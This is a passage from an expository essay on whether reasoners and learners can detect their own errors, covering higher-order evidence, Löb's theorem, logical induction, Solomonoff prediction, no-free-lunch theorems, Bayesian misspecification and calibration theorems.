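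Philosophers who defend a steadfast view reply that Aisha's oxygen supply has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. If her figures supported the conclusion before she looked at the altimeter, they still do. Others say she should stay confident about the fuel but doubt that her evidence supports that confidence. Sophie Horowitz objects that this compromise permits bootstrapping. After several such flights, Aisha could count all her conclusions as correct and infer from that record that she had never been impaired.

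### Is such evidence misleading or superfluous?

In *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?*, Tal defends the steadfast side. Suppose someone learns that one of their beliefs is probably irrational. If the belief is in fact rational, the news is misleading. If it is irrational, their existing evidence already required them to change it, so the news is superfluous. They may not know which is true, but they know that the news is either misleading or superfluous. Tal concludes that the news can't justify a change of belief.

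Tal compares people who revise their beliefs because of higher-order evidence to a traveller who has accurate, easy directions to Rome but swaps them for a stranger's. The stranger's directions may be quicker or may lead somewhere else, so swapping would be wrong if the traveller is obliged to reach Rome.

Tal acknowledges that the comparison is weak in one respect, because the traveller can easily follow the good directions, while people often can't tell what their evidence supports. Aisha's figures support the right answer, but half the pilots in her position misread theirs. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield therefore distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. People who must leave home at 10:30 but always run late should plan to leave at 10:00, although a plan to leave at 10:30 would be better if they could stick to it.

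A simple penalty shows the difference. The penalty for a belief is the square of the gap between a person's confidence in it and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The table gives the average penalty for pilots at Aisha's altitude.

| Plan | How often the conclusion is right | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the figures without error and be 99 percent confident | 99 percent | 0.01 |
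| Attempt the calculation and be 99 percent confident | 50 percent | 0.49 |
| Attempt the calculation and be 50 percent confident | 50 percent | 0.25 |

The plan in the top row is best, but impaired pilots can't carry it out, and the cautious plan is clearly the better of the other two. Tal could accept this, since in Tal's view heeding higher-order evidence is prudent, like getting enough sleep before a hard problem, but not rationally required. Much of the dispute is then about what "rational" means. A reasoner who wants fewer errors should take the prudent course whether or not rationality requires it.

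The type of evidence also matters. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Dorst (2020) points out that the term "higher-order evidence" covers both evidence about whether one's ways of responding to evidence are reliable and evidence about which opinions one's evidence supports. Tal's dilemma is about whether a belief is rational, whereas Aisha's statistic is about how often pilots are right and is useful to someone who can't verify her own calculation.

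The pilot can use her statistic to detect a possible error but not to correct it, because she can't work out the right answer from it. Tal calls such evidence non-directional. If the pilot knew instead that pilots at that altitude overestimate their fuel by a tenth on average, she could correct her figure. In both cases she relies on the altimeter and the records of other pilots, which are outside her own reasoning.

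### Contradictions and coherent errors

A reasoner can find some errors without outside input. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance and no rain a 40 percent chance, the forecaster can tell that at least one figure is wrong without waiting to see the weather. Someone who treats these probabilities as fair prices will pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and 40 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't, and lose 10 cents whether or not it rains.

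Finding a contradiction can take a lot of work. A hundred yes-or-no claims allow about 10^30 combinations of true and false, and a conflict may involve dozens of the claims. Finding a contradiction also isn't enough to determine which belief to give up. The forecaster could settle on a 70 percent chance of rain and a 30 percent chance of no rain, or on 60 and 40, and both are consistent. If it rains on 60 percent of such days, the forecaster who chooses 70 and 30 is coherent but still wrong by ten percentage points.

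Coherent errors are much harder to find. Suppose Roxanne has no dipstick but knows when she drives and when she refuels. If the needle climbs from "¼" to "full" during a long drive, the readings contradict what she knows, so she can tell something is wrong. But suppose the gauge reads five litres too high at every level she encounters. The needle then falls when she drives and rises by the right amount when she refuels, so her beliefs about the fuel are consistent. She will discover the error when the car stops with fuel still showing on the gauge, but that is a new observation.

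Coherence is weak evidence of accuracy when one faulty source shapes all the beliefs. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, part of a discussion of a book by the philosopher Ted Poston, raises a related objection to theories that base justification on coherence, which is that coherence may only pass on or strengthen justification that beliefs already have. Coherent probabilities can also be inaccurate. The statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated, and it must expect this even if it is not.

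### What a proof system can't prove about itself

Higher-order evidence can also count against the rule that people should heed it. If respected philosophers reject the rule, those who follow it seem to have reason to doubt it. Elga exempts the rule from such doubts, arguing that a reasoner's most basic methods must support their own use. However, mathematical logic places a strict limit on how far a system can prove its own reliability.

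A proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Let T be a system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Since sentences and proofs can be coded as numbers, T contains a sentence that says "T proves P", abbreviated □P. One might want T to prove □P → P for every sentence P, meaning that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that this is possible only in a useless way:

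If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof is short. Suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. A method invented by Kurt Gödel yields a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P. In effect, S says "if T proves this sentence, then P".
2. If T proves S, it also proves □S → P. It proves □S as well, because it can check its own proof of S. From these two it proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
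3. Together with the starting assumption, this gives □S → P.
4. That is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T therefore also proves □S, and by step 3 it proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for sentences that it proves anyway. If it proved this for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including false ones. Taking P to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's earlier result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

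A system's proof of its own consistency would be a poor check. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so no result of the test would count against the system. Mathematicians can prove in set theory that arithmetic is consistent, but they then rely on set theory's stronger axioms, which are outside input to arithmetic. Löb's theorem also applies to set theory, so set theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

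### Self-trust with probabilities

A reasoner that uses probabilities can have a weaker form of trust in itself. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and updates them daily as a separate process supplies proved theorems, which are its outside input. For instance, before anyone has computed the billionth digit of π, the program might give a 10 percent chance that the digit is 7.

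The researchers treat the probabilities as prices. For a sentence with a probability of 30%, traders can buy or sell a 30-cent bet that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. If the program priced the claim "this digit is 7" at 30 cents for digit after digit, a trader could sell 100 such bets for $30 and expect to pay out about $10. A program is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. The researchers prove that such a program exists by constructing one. It simulates a growing collection of traders, gives each a limited budget, and sets prices each day so that the traders together make almost no profit.

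Self-trust follows from this criterion. Suppose today's prices imply that a sentence has only a 60 percent chance of being true if its price next year is above 80 cents. A trader could pay 60 cents for a bet on the sentence that is void unless next year's price is above 80 cents, and resell the bet at a profit if it is. A logical inductor can't leave such opportunities open indefinitely. In the long run, the probability it now gives a sentence, assuming its later probability will be above 80 percent, must be at least about 80 percent.

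This self-trust avoids Löb's problem because it is approximate. An example is the sentence "the inductor's probability for this sentence today is below 50 percent". If the probability is clearly below 50 percent, the sentence is true and its probability is too low. If the probability is 50 percent or more, the sentence is false and its probability is too high. Over a series of such sentences, one per day, the inductor's probabilities approach 50 percent. The self-trust theorem avoids a sharp cut-off by giving only partial weight to probabilities close to the threshold.

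A logical inductor also becomes confident that its axioms won't lead to a contradiction in any proof up to a given length, such as a million symbols. Its probability that arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, settles strictly between 0 and 1. But these guarantees concern the long run and don't ensure that the probabilities are accurate at any particular time. The known program is also far too slow to use.

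Self-trust also does not protect an inductor from false axioms. Suppose the axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent is added to arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's result implies that the enlarged system is too, so no one can derive a contradiction from it. An inductor that receives this system's theorems will become nearly certain that arithmetic contains a contradiction, and nearly certain that no proof of a million symbols or fewer reaches one. It will keep reaching the same conclusions as the length limit rises, and will never find a reason to reject the false axiom.

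## Is there a learner that can correct every error?

The logical inductor cannot correct its false axiom because it never treats the axiom as one possibility among several. A Bayesian learner that considers every hypothesis might be able to correct any error, given enough data. Its only outside input would be new observations, since nobody would tell it that its method was wrong.

### What a positive weight guarantees

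Suppose a learner predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each of its hypotheses has a prior weight w and gives a probability μ(x) to every finite sequence x. The learner's own probability for x, ξ(x), is the weighted sum of these probabilities, which Sterkenburg calls a Bayesian mixture. A mixture combines hypotheses the same way Sterkenburg's scheme combines forecasting methods, so the same bound holds. Because ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x), the learner's total log loss (the sum of its −log penalties) exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most −log w. For a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1000, the excess is at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

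According to a second theorem, if the hypothesis that generates the data has positive weight, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Suppose a learner gives a weight of 0.999 to a fair coin and 0.001 to a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. If the coin is in fact the biased one, each toss moves the odds towards that hypothesis by about 0.53 bits on average. The learner will be roughly undecided after 19 tosses and usually close to certain after 50.

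Neither theorem helps when a hypothesis has zero weight, because −log w is then infinite and Bayes' rule never raises a weight from zero. If the learner had given weight only to the fair coin, it would still assign heads a probability of one half after a million heads in a row.

The second theorem also covers only predictions of the data, not beliefs about their cause. A learner that allows for an offset in its scale will come to predict the readings as well as possible without being able to determine the person's weight.

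### A sequence that defeats any given program

To avoid zero weights, a designer could try to include every hypothesis that a computer can calculate. Each hypothesis is a program, and programs are finite texts, so they can be listed and given weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This mixture would converge to the truth whenever the truth is computable, and its total loss would never exceed that of any rival a computer can run by more than a fixed amount.

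Unfortunately, no computer can run the mixture. Putnam proved this in 1963, and the proof is short in Sterkenburg's version. Take any program that reads the bits so far and outputs a probability for the next one. Then build a sequence as follows:

1. Run the program on the bits so far.
2. If it gives 1 a probability of at most one half, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
3. Repeat with the longer sequence.

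The program gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most one half. Its log loss is therefore at least one bit at every step, and its predictions never converge to the true sequence. Yet the sequence is computable, because a second program can run the first one, apply step 2 and predict every bit with certainty.

Laplace's rule, (m + 1)/(n + 2), shows how simple such a sequence can be. The rule first gives 1 a probability of one half, so the first bit is 1. It then gives 1 a probability of two thirds, so the second bit is 0, which brings the probability back to one half. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0, and Laplace's rule stays near 50 percent forever, even though anyone looking at the bits could continue the pattern.

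A programmer could extend the rule to cover alternating patterns, but the improved program would fail on some other sequence. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes results by Belot that extend this point to several kinds of predictor. For each such predictor, there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and some others, so none is the best.

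### Solomonoff's attempt to escape

The universal mixture isn't computable because no program can pick out exactly those programs that always give valid probabilities. Some programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general procedure can identify them all. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that also includes programs that may never give an answer, which removes the need to sort the programs first. Leonid Levin later made the proposal rigorous.

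In this larger class, the probabilities of the possible continuations may add up to less than one, because a program can stop producing output partway through. A computer can approximate these probabilities only from below, by running all the programs for longer and longer and adding probability as outputs appear. But the mixture over this class is itself a member of the class, so it seems to avoid Putnam's argument. In the usual presentation, shorter programs get more weight, which enthusiasts see as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

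Sterkenburg argues that the escape fails when the learner has to make a prediction. The probability that the next bit is 1 is a ratio, ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1. The computed values of both parts rise as the computation continues, so the ratio may go up or down. If a computer could nevertheless approximate the predictions from below, someone could write 1s until the approximated probability of another 1 passed one half, write a 0 instead, and repeat this forever. This would produce a computable sequence on which the predictions never settle, although the mixture is supposed to succeed on all computable sequences.

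The remaining option is a calculation that eventually settles on the right prediction, without any sign of when it has. Someone who needs a forecast by tomorrow has to stop it at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary program, and Putnam's proof applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

Some researchers still think practical learners should try to approximate Solomonoff's mixture. Sterkenburg replies that any computable predictor approximates some version of it, because the definition leaves open which universal computer runs the programs. If he is right, the advice means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. That is still fairly good advice, because adding a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1000 raises the mixture's total log loss by at most about 0.0014 bits. The main obstacles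 are computing time and thinking of the hypothesis.

### Averaging over all possible worlds

Putnam's sequence is built to defeat one particular program. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to all learners, and they show that under one way of averaging, no learner does better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table compares two rules that both guess T on the first day. After that, one predicts that the oatmeal will be the same as it was the day before, and the other predicts the opposite.

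| History | Errors when predicting the same | Errors when predicting the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible rules makes no errors in one history, one error in each of three others, two errors in each of another three, and three errors in the last. Each rule is therefore wrong half the time on average across the eight histories.

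In the version for classification, there are finitely many possible cases, each with one of two labels, and a learner sees the labels of only some of them. Every learning algorithm then has an expected error rate of exactly one half on the unseen cases, averaged with equal weight over all possible labellings. This is because, for any unseen case, the labellings that fit the training data are split evenly between the two labels.

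The theorem also applies to methods that learners use to check themselves. In cross-validation, a researcher trains several algorithms on part of the data, tests them on the rest, and picks the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, considers a scientist who picks the one that does worst instead. Averaged over all possible worlds, picking the worst does just as well on unseen cases as picking the best.

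But equal weighting is a drastic assumption. It treats each unseen label as a fair coin toss whatever the learner has already seen, so it describes a world in which learning is impossible. Wolpert, who first proved the theorems, uses it as a mathematical tool to show that an algorithm's success depends on how well it matches the problems it meets, and does not claim that the real world is like this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the assumption lacks any justification, but they accept a weaker result that doesn't need it: for any algorithm that receives only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well.

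A learner only has to work well in the world it is in, so this weaker result is no reason to treat all learners as equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses assumptions about the problem. Mathematicians can then prove that an algorithm does well relative to its model. This is a convincing defence of cross-validation against its reverse. But the user still has to choose the model, and a learner can't use a guarantee relative to its model to find out that the model is wrong.

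### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Berk was the first to study what happens to a Bayesian learner's posterior under misspecification, in 1966, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). If the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the posterior usually concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth. Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence:

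D(p, q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y))

This is the extra log loss per observation, on average, for a forecaster who uses the probabilities q when the true ones are p.

A person might not choose the hypothesis that is closest in this sense. Suppose it rains on 10 percent of days, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, 1 percent and 30 percent. The divergence is 0.21 bits for 1 percent and 0.17 bits for 30 percent, so the learner settles on 30 percent, although 1 percent is numerically nearer to the true figure. If the priors are equal and it rains on exactly 100 of the first 1,000 days, the odds in favour of 30 percent exceed a trillion to one.

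Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extend this result to very large classes of hypotheses. Their result holds if the prior puts enough weight near the closest hypothesis and the class is not too complex. They also show that misspecification can be harmless. For example, a learner that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still find the right curve through its data.

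A misspecified learner may also fail to settle on the closest hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. After heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to zero plus noise. After tails, they set both x and y to exactly zero. Their learner fitted polynomial curves of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumed that the noise was the same for every x. The correct curve, a flat line at zero, was in the class and had substantial prior weight, but the learner favored wiggly curves when it had 100 data points. In the main experiments, the favored models became more complex as data accumulated.

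The noiseless points at zero cause the problem. An average of many wiggly curves can express little uncertainty near zero and more elsewhere, which no single hypothesis in the class can do. The average therefore has a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, even though it predicts y less well. Cross-validation and other common model selection methods also had serious problems with these data.

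Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the learner update more cautiously by raising the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Their algorithm chooses η from the data, and in this example it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. So a learner can repair some effects of misspecification using only its data and a better updating rule. But the hypothesis class still contains no hypothesis in which the noise depends on x. The researchers also say that whether real data cause similar failures needs further study.

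### Errors that a fixed class cannot reach

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that a learner with a fixed class of hypotheses can have "unreachable" errors, which it can't correct because it can't express the hypothesis that would correct them. More data won't help, since updating never adds hypotheses. In Thomas's account, a language model's architecture, vocabulary and maximum text length define a family of probability distributions over the next piece of text, and training selects one of them. Only a change to the architecture or the interface alters the family, and engineers normally make such changes. Thomas concludes that general intelligence requires the ability to invent new hypotheses and criticise them, much as Popper described.

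The premise about updating is correct, but a fixed class can still be large. A language model's class consists of distributions over text, and text can express almost any theory, including ones the model's builders never considered. A model can also write a program that fits a kind of curve it has never encountered. The class that Thomas describes stays fixed, but it places little restriction on the theories the model can write down. The argument doesn't settle whether the model will find the right theory and prefer it to the others.

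Some of the errors Thomas describes also arise because the learner only observes. If two quantities rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. A learner that represents only correlations can't express these alternatives. Even one that can express all three may be unable to tell which is true from observation alone, because they can produce the same data. It would then need an experiment that changes one of the quantities, however large its hypothesis class.

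### Learners that extend their own class

An agent that writes programs might avoid Thomas's conclusion by adding hypotheses whenever its current ones fail. This can make it a much better learner, but not a universal one. If the agent follows a computable procedure and always produces a prediction, the whole agent is a computable predictor, however often it rewrites itself, so Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which it fails. To avoid this failure, it would need something other than data and computation, such as suggestions from people, which would be outside input.

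Extending the class can also make a learner lose a standard statistical guarantee. The guarantee is that, whatever the source of the data, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough to come close to the best hypothesis in the class with high probability. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies learners that modify themselves whenever a change increases some measure of their success. A class's capacity is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Such a learner keeps the guarantee if and only if there is an upper limit on the capacity of all the classes it could ever reach, taken together.

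Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that separates points on a line into two groups using the sign of a polynomial, and raises the degree whenever this seems to help. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 different points, including random ones. If the learner measures its success by its fit to those points, it will reach a perfect score whether or not it has learned anything. Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and the new model class stays below a capacity limit that depends on the amount of data.

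The capacity limit makes self-extension safer but restricts which errors the learner can correct. A learner that observes the limit has, in effect, one large fixed class from the start, and it can't correct errors that require a hypothesis outside that class. A learner without a limit loses the guarantee but may still succeed. For example, a Bayesian mixture over polynomials of every degree can converge on the right degree, though no fixed number of examples is enough in every case. A learner also can't always find out whether a new class is safe to adopt. Caro (2021) proves in *Undecidability of Learnability* that no general procedure can decide, for every class, whether it is learnable in this sense.

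A learner must also recognise when to extend its class of rules. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision in an artificial environment. The learner sees 0-or-1 labels at 16 ordered positions, and each label has an 8 percent chance of being flipped. Each of its current rules assigns 1 to every position from some point upwards. The learner can accept a penalty to open a richer family of rules, in which the run of 1s may end before the last position.

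The learner can find evidence that its family is inadequate, without knowing the alternative, by comparing its best rule with a catch-all predictor that keeps count of the labels seen at each position. If the family is adequate, the catch-all has at most a 1 percent chance of ever making the data 100 times as probable as the best rule does. Otherwise, the evidence against the family keeps growing. This comparison detects an error but doesn't supply the rule that would repair it.

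The best decision also depends on the penalty for opening the richer family and on how many predictions remain. Small networks trained in this environment learned when to open it. Existing language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, did not. Their predictions shifted in response to the failures, but their decisions stayed the same when they had only the history. When the researchers told them how much they would gain by opening the richer family, they weighed the gain against the penalty only if they reasoned at length first. The researchers had supplied the richer family, so none of these learners had to invent it.

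Even a learner that compares its model with a better one may keep the wrong model, if its own actions determine what it observes. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, considers an agent that switches to a rival model whenever the rival explains the data sufficiently better. Ba proves that the agent can keep a wrong model whichever rival it considers, including the true one, if the wrong model correctly predicts the results of the actions it leads to. The agent must start with beliefs close to those that sustain the error, because with more open-minded beliefs it would switch to some rival. In one of Ba's applications, extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and so see nothing that contradicts their pessimism, while extremely optimistic investors buy shares and gradually learn what the market is really like.

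## Can a forecaster discover that its own probabilities are wrong?

A learner that lacks the right hypothesis might still notice from its own record that something is wrong. If a weather forecaster gave rain a 30 percent chance on 200 days and it rained on 120 of them, most people would conclude that the forecaster's probabilities were too low. A forecaster that follows the Bayesian rules exactly can't draw this conclusion, even though it learns the outcome of every forecast, which is far more outside input than a closed loop provides.

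### Dawid's theorem

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent forecaster is certain that it will be well calibrated in the long run. Each day the forecaster states a probability of rain for the next day, calculated by Bayes' rule from a fixed prior and everything known so far, including all earlier forecasts and outcomes. A critic selects days on which to test the forecasts, such as Sundays, days after rain, or days with a forecast close to 30 percent. The critic must decide whether a day counts before its weather is known; otherwise the critic could pick only dry days and every forecaster would fail.

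For any such selection that includes infinitely many days, the forecaster's own prior assigns probability one to the event that the difference between the average forecast for those days and the share of them with rain converges to zero.

The proof treats forecasts as fair bets. Each day's gap is the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, minus the forecast. If the forecast is 30 percent, the gap is 0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 with probability 0.7, so under the forecaster's own probabilities it averages zero, whatever happened on earlier days. Dawid divides the gap on the nth selected day by n and adds up the results. Each gap has variance at most 1/4, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so the variance of the total never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. A running total of fair bets with bounded variance converges with probability one, which implies that the average gap shrinks to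 zero.

All the probabilities in this argument come from the forecaster's prior, so the theorem describes what the forecaster believes, not how the weather behaves. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent but will probably be wrong within days.

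### Evidence that the forecaster must discount

Suppose that each day a forecaster states a temperature that it thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. After 100 days, the maximum has been above the stated temperature 80 times. The chance of a fair coin landing heads at least 80 times in 100 tosses is about 1 in 1.8 billion, so an onlooker would say that the forecaster guesses too low.

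The forecaster can't agree. By its own probabilities, each day was a fair toss whatever had happened before, because it already knew the earlier results when it chose that day's temperature. This makes the tosses independent in its view, so a run of heads doesn't change the chance of heads on the next toss. Dawid concludes that a coherent forecaster must completely discount the possibility of being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. *The calibration question* accepts that people who treat probabilities as personal beliefs may attribute a bad record to luck, but adds that they must weigh this against a sense that their own knowledge is inadequate.

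Dawid shows that a forecaster can't coherently correct its probabilities by recalibrating them against its past record, because it would then have two probabilities for one event. For example, if it has rained on only 20 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, the forecaster might announce 20 percent the next time its calculation gives 30. It can't explain the difference by saying that 30 percent was its probability before seeing the record and 20 percent its probability after, because the record was already among the data that produced the 30 percent.

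Kadane finds nothing unreasonable in the theorem, because a forecaster with a complete prior has already decided how to respond to every possible record and has no reason to change anything when one of them occurs. Kadane also thinks that no human could construct such a prior, since no one could even list the possible events. This is a fair defence of the ideal forecaster, but it doesn't help a real one. A computer program can follow a fixed prior exactly, but that prior will usually leave out a great deal.

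### Right on average, wrong after rain

One of Dawid's examples shows how such an omission can go unnoticed. Suppose that rain follows a rainy day 80 percent of the time and a dry day 20 percent of the time. A forecaster instead assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of all other days, and initially treats every value of that chance as equally likely. It therefore forecasts by Laplace's rule. The table shows the expected results over 1,000 days, once the forecasts have settled.

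| Days tested | Number | Rainy | Share rainy | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 50 percent | About 50 percent |
| After a rainy day | 500 | 400 | 80 percent | About 50 percent |
| After a dry day | 500 | 100 | 20 percent | About 50 percent |

On days after rain, the forecasts are 30 percentage points too low, but a critic who looks only at all the days together finds nothing wrong. If each day had an independent 50 percent chance of rain, the probability of 400 or more rainy days out of 500 would be below 1 in 10^40. The forecaster has all the data in the table but keeps forecasting 50 percent, because no hypothesis in its class makes the chance of rain depend on the previous day's weather.

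A coherent forecaster could correct this error through ordinary updating rather than recalibration if it had given even a small prior probability to the hypothesis that each day tends to repeat the previous day's weather.

Dawid wondered whether a prior could be rich enough to pass every calibration test on every possible weather sequence. He thought this doubtful but not impossible.

### An adversary that controls the weather

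Three years later, Oakes settled the matter in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* by imagining an adversary who makes the chance of rain depend on the forecast, so that the two are never equal. A forecast of 70 percent, for instance, leads to a 30 percent chance of rain. Rain then falls on about 30 percent of the days with that forecast, and more experience never makes the two figures match.

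Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), describes a simpler adversary, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Either forecasts below 50 percent or forecasts of at least 50 percent must recur forever, and both kinds are always wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Putnam used almost the same trick against universal prediction. Against Laplace's rule, Belot's adversary again produces an alternating sequence, with rain every second day. The forecasts approach 50 percent, which matches the overall frequency of rain, but the forecaster fails when forecasts below 50 percent are checked separately from the rest.

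Weather doesn't react to forecasts, but some outcomes do. For example, if enough drivers avoid a road because a jam is forecast, the jam may not happen.

### How common is failure?

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, more than any infinite list could hold. There are even uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails. Schervish concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid replied that such sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives the whole set of them a probability of zero. An uncountable set can be tiny. For example, the numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written in base three without the digit 1 are uncountable, but their total length on the number line is zero.

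Belot answers with a different way of measuring size, based on a game. Two players take turns adding a finite block of days to a sequence of weather, and the second player wants the forecaster to fail. On each of her turns, she makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent, until the average error is at least 25 points either on the days with forecasts below 50 percent or on the other days. The first player can repair the averages with a very long block of weather that fits the forecasts, but the second player always gets another turn and can spoil them again, so the errors never settle at zero.

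Topologists call the first player's winning set of sequences "meagre" if the second player can always win, and they regard the sequences outside that set as typical. Any given forecaster therefore fails on typical sequences. Because there are only countably many programs, every computable forecaster fails on the same typical sequences.

We can't learn from either measure of size how often forecasters fail in practice. Dawid's probability of zero is calculated from the forecasters' own priors, which are what is in doubt. The forecaster in the rain example also gave a probability of zero to the weather pattern that actually occurred. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) compares the two approaches in another field and points out that, in general, which sets have measure zero depends on the chosen measure.

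Belot's measure requires no prior, but "typical" in his sense does not mean probable. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches one half with probability one, yet the set of sequences in which this happens is meagre. The topological result does show that no finite record, however good, rules out later failure. Actual forecasters can still do well. Dawid cites research that found experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

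Belot accepts that practical statisticians need not worry much about the result. He is criticizing the philosophical view that rationality requires coherent probabilities. That view would require people to be certain of succeeding at a task even when they know that they fail in most possible cases, in the topological sense of "most". The criticism seems fair to apply to Dawid's theorem, because the certainty comes from the form of the prior rather than from any evidence about the forecaster's skill.

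### Forecasts with a random last digit

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together, even if an adversary chooses the weather, as long as the adversary cannot see the random draw in advance. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recounts that journals repeatedly rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

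*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) sets out the rules of the game. Each day, the forecaster chooses a probability of rain and the adversary simultaneously chooses whether it rains, then each sees the other's choice. The adversary may use the whole history, but doesn't know the forecaster's random choice for the current day.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to decide between 49 and 51 percent. An adversary who wants rain only after forecasts below 50 percent now has to guess which number came up, so in the long run it rains about equally often after both. If the adversary makes it rain every day, the forecaster sees that both numbers were too low and moves to higher ones. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* shows that choosing randomly between two nearly equal probabilities is enough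 for calibration in general.

Hart's proof starts with the easier case in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. The forecaster can then work out the true chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to a grid of allowed forecasts. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies to finite games in which players may randomise. It implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy of the adversary, it also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an expected average error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for one point.

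Mathematicians have since improved this rate slightly. In Hart's bound, the total error over T days grows like T^(2/3). Dai and Fishelson reduce the exponent to about 0.663, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) reports a proof that the exponent can't go below 0.54389. Ignoring constant factors, exponents of 0.663 and 0.54389 give average errors of 0.95 and 0.18 percentage points after a million days.

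Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that calibration is again impossible if the adversary sees the random choice. In their workaround, the forecaster states a narrow interval and the critic judges it by whichever end is closer to the outcome. Another option is a more forgiving test, smooth calibration, which treats forecasts of 49 and 51 percent as nearly the same. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give a method without randomness that passes this test with a total error of at most √(2T). *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that no forecaster's error can grow more slowly than order √T.

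All these methods need the outcomes, because they work by correcting past errors. In Perdomo and Recht's simplest case, the forecaster only has to make its average forecast match the share of rainy days. It keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, and forecasts 100 percent if the total is positive and 0 percent otherwise. The resulting forecast simply repeats yesterday's weather, and after T days the average forecast differs from the share of rainy days by at most 1/T. The forecaster needs no theory of the weather, but it can't update the total without a record of whether it rained. If a faulty gauge misses half of the rainy days, the average forecast will match the gauge's record and be about half the true share.

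Such a forecaster also gives up coherence in Dawid's sense. It chooses its probabilities to adjust its record, so they need not reflect what it believes will happen tomorrow.

### Checking the model from outside it

Dawid points out that the theorem creates no dilemma for the users of a statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. They rely on the system only while it seems to work, and they change or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. He thinks people should treat their own probabilities in the same tentative way, even though this is incoherent, and admits that nothing guarantees better results.

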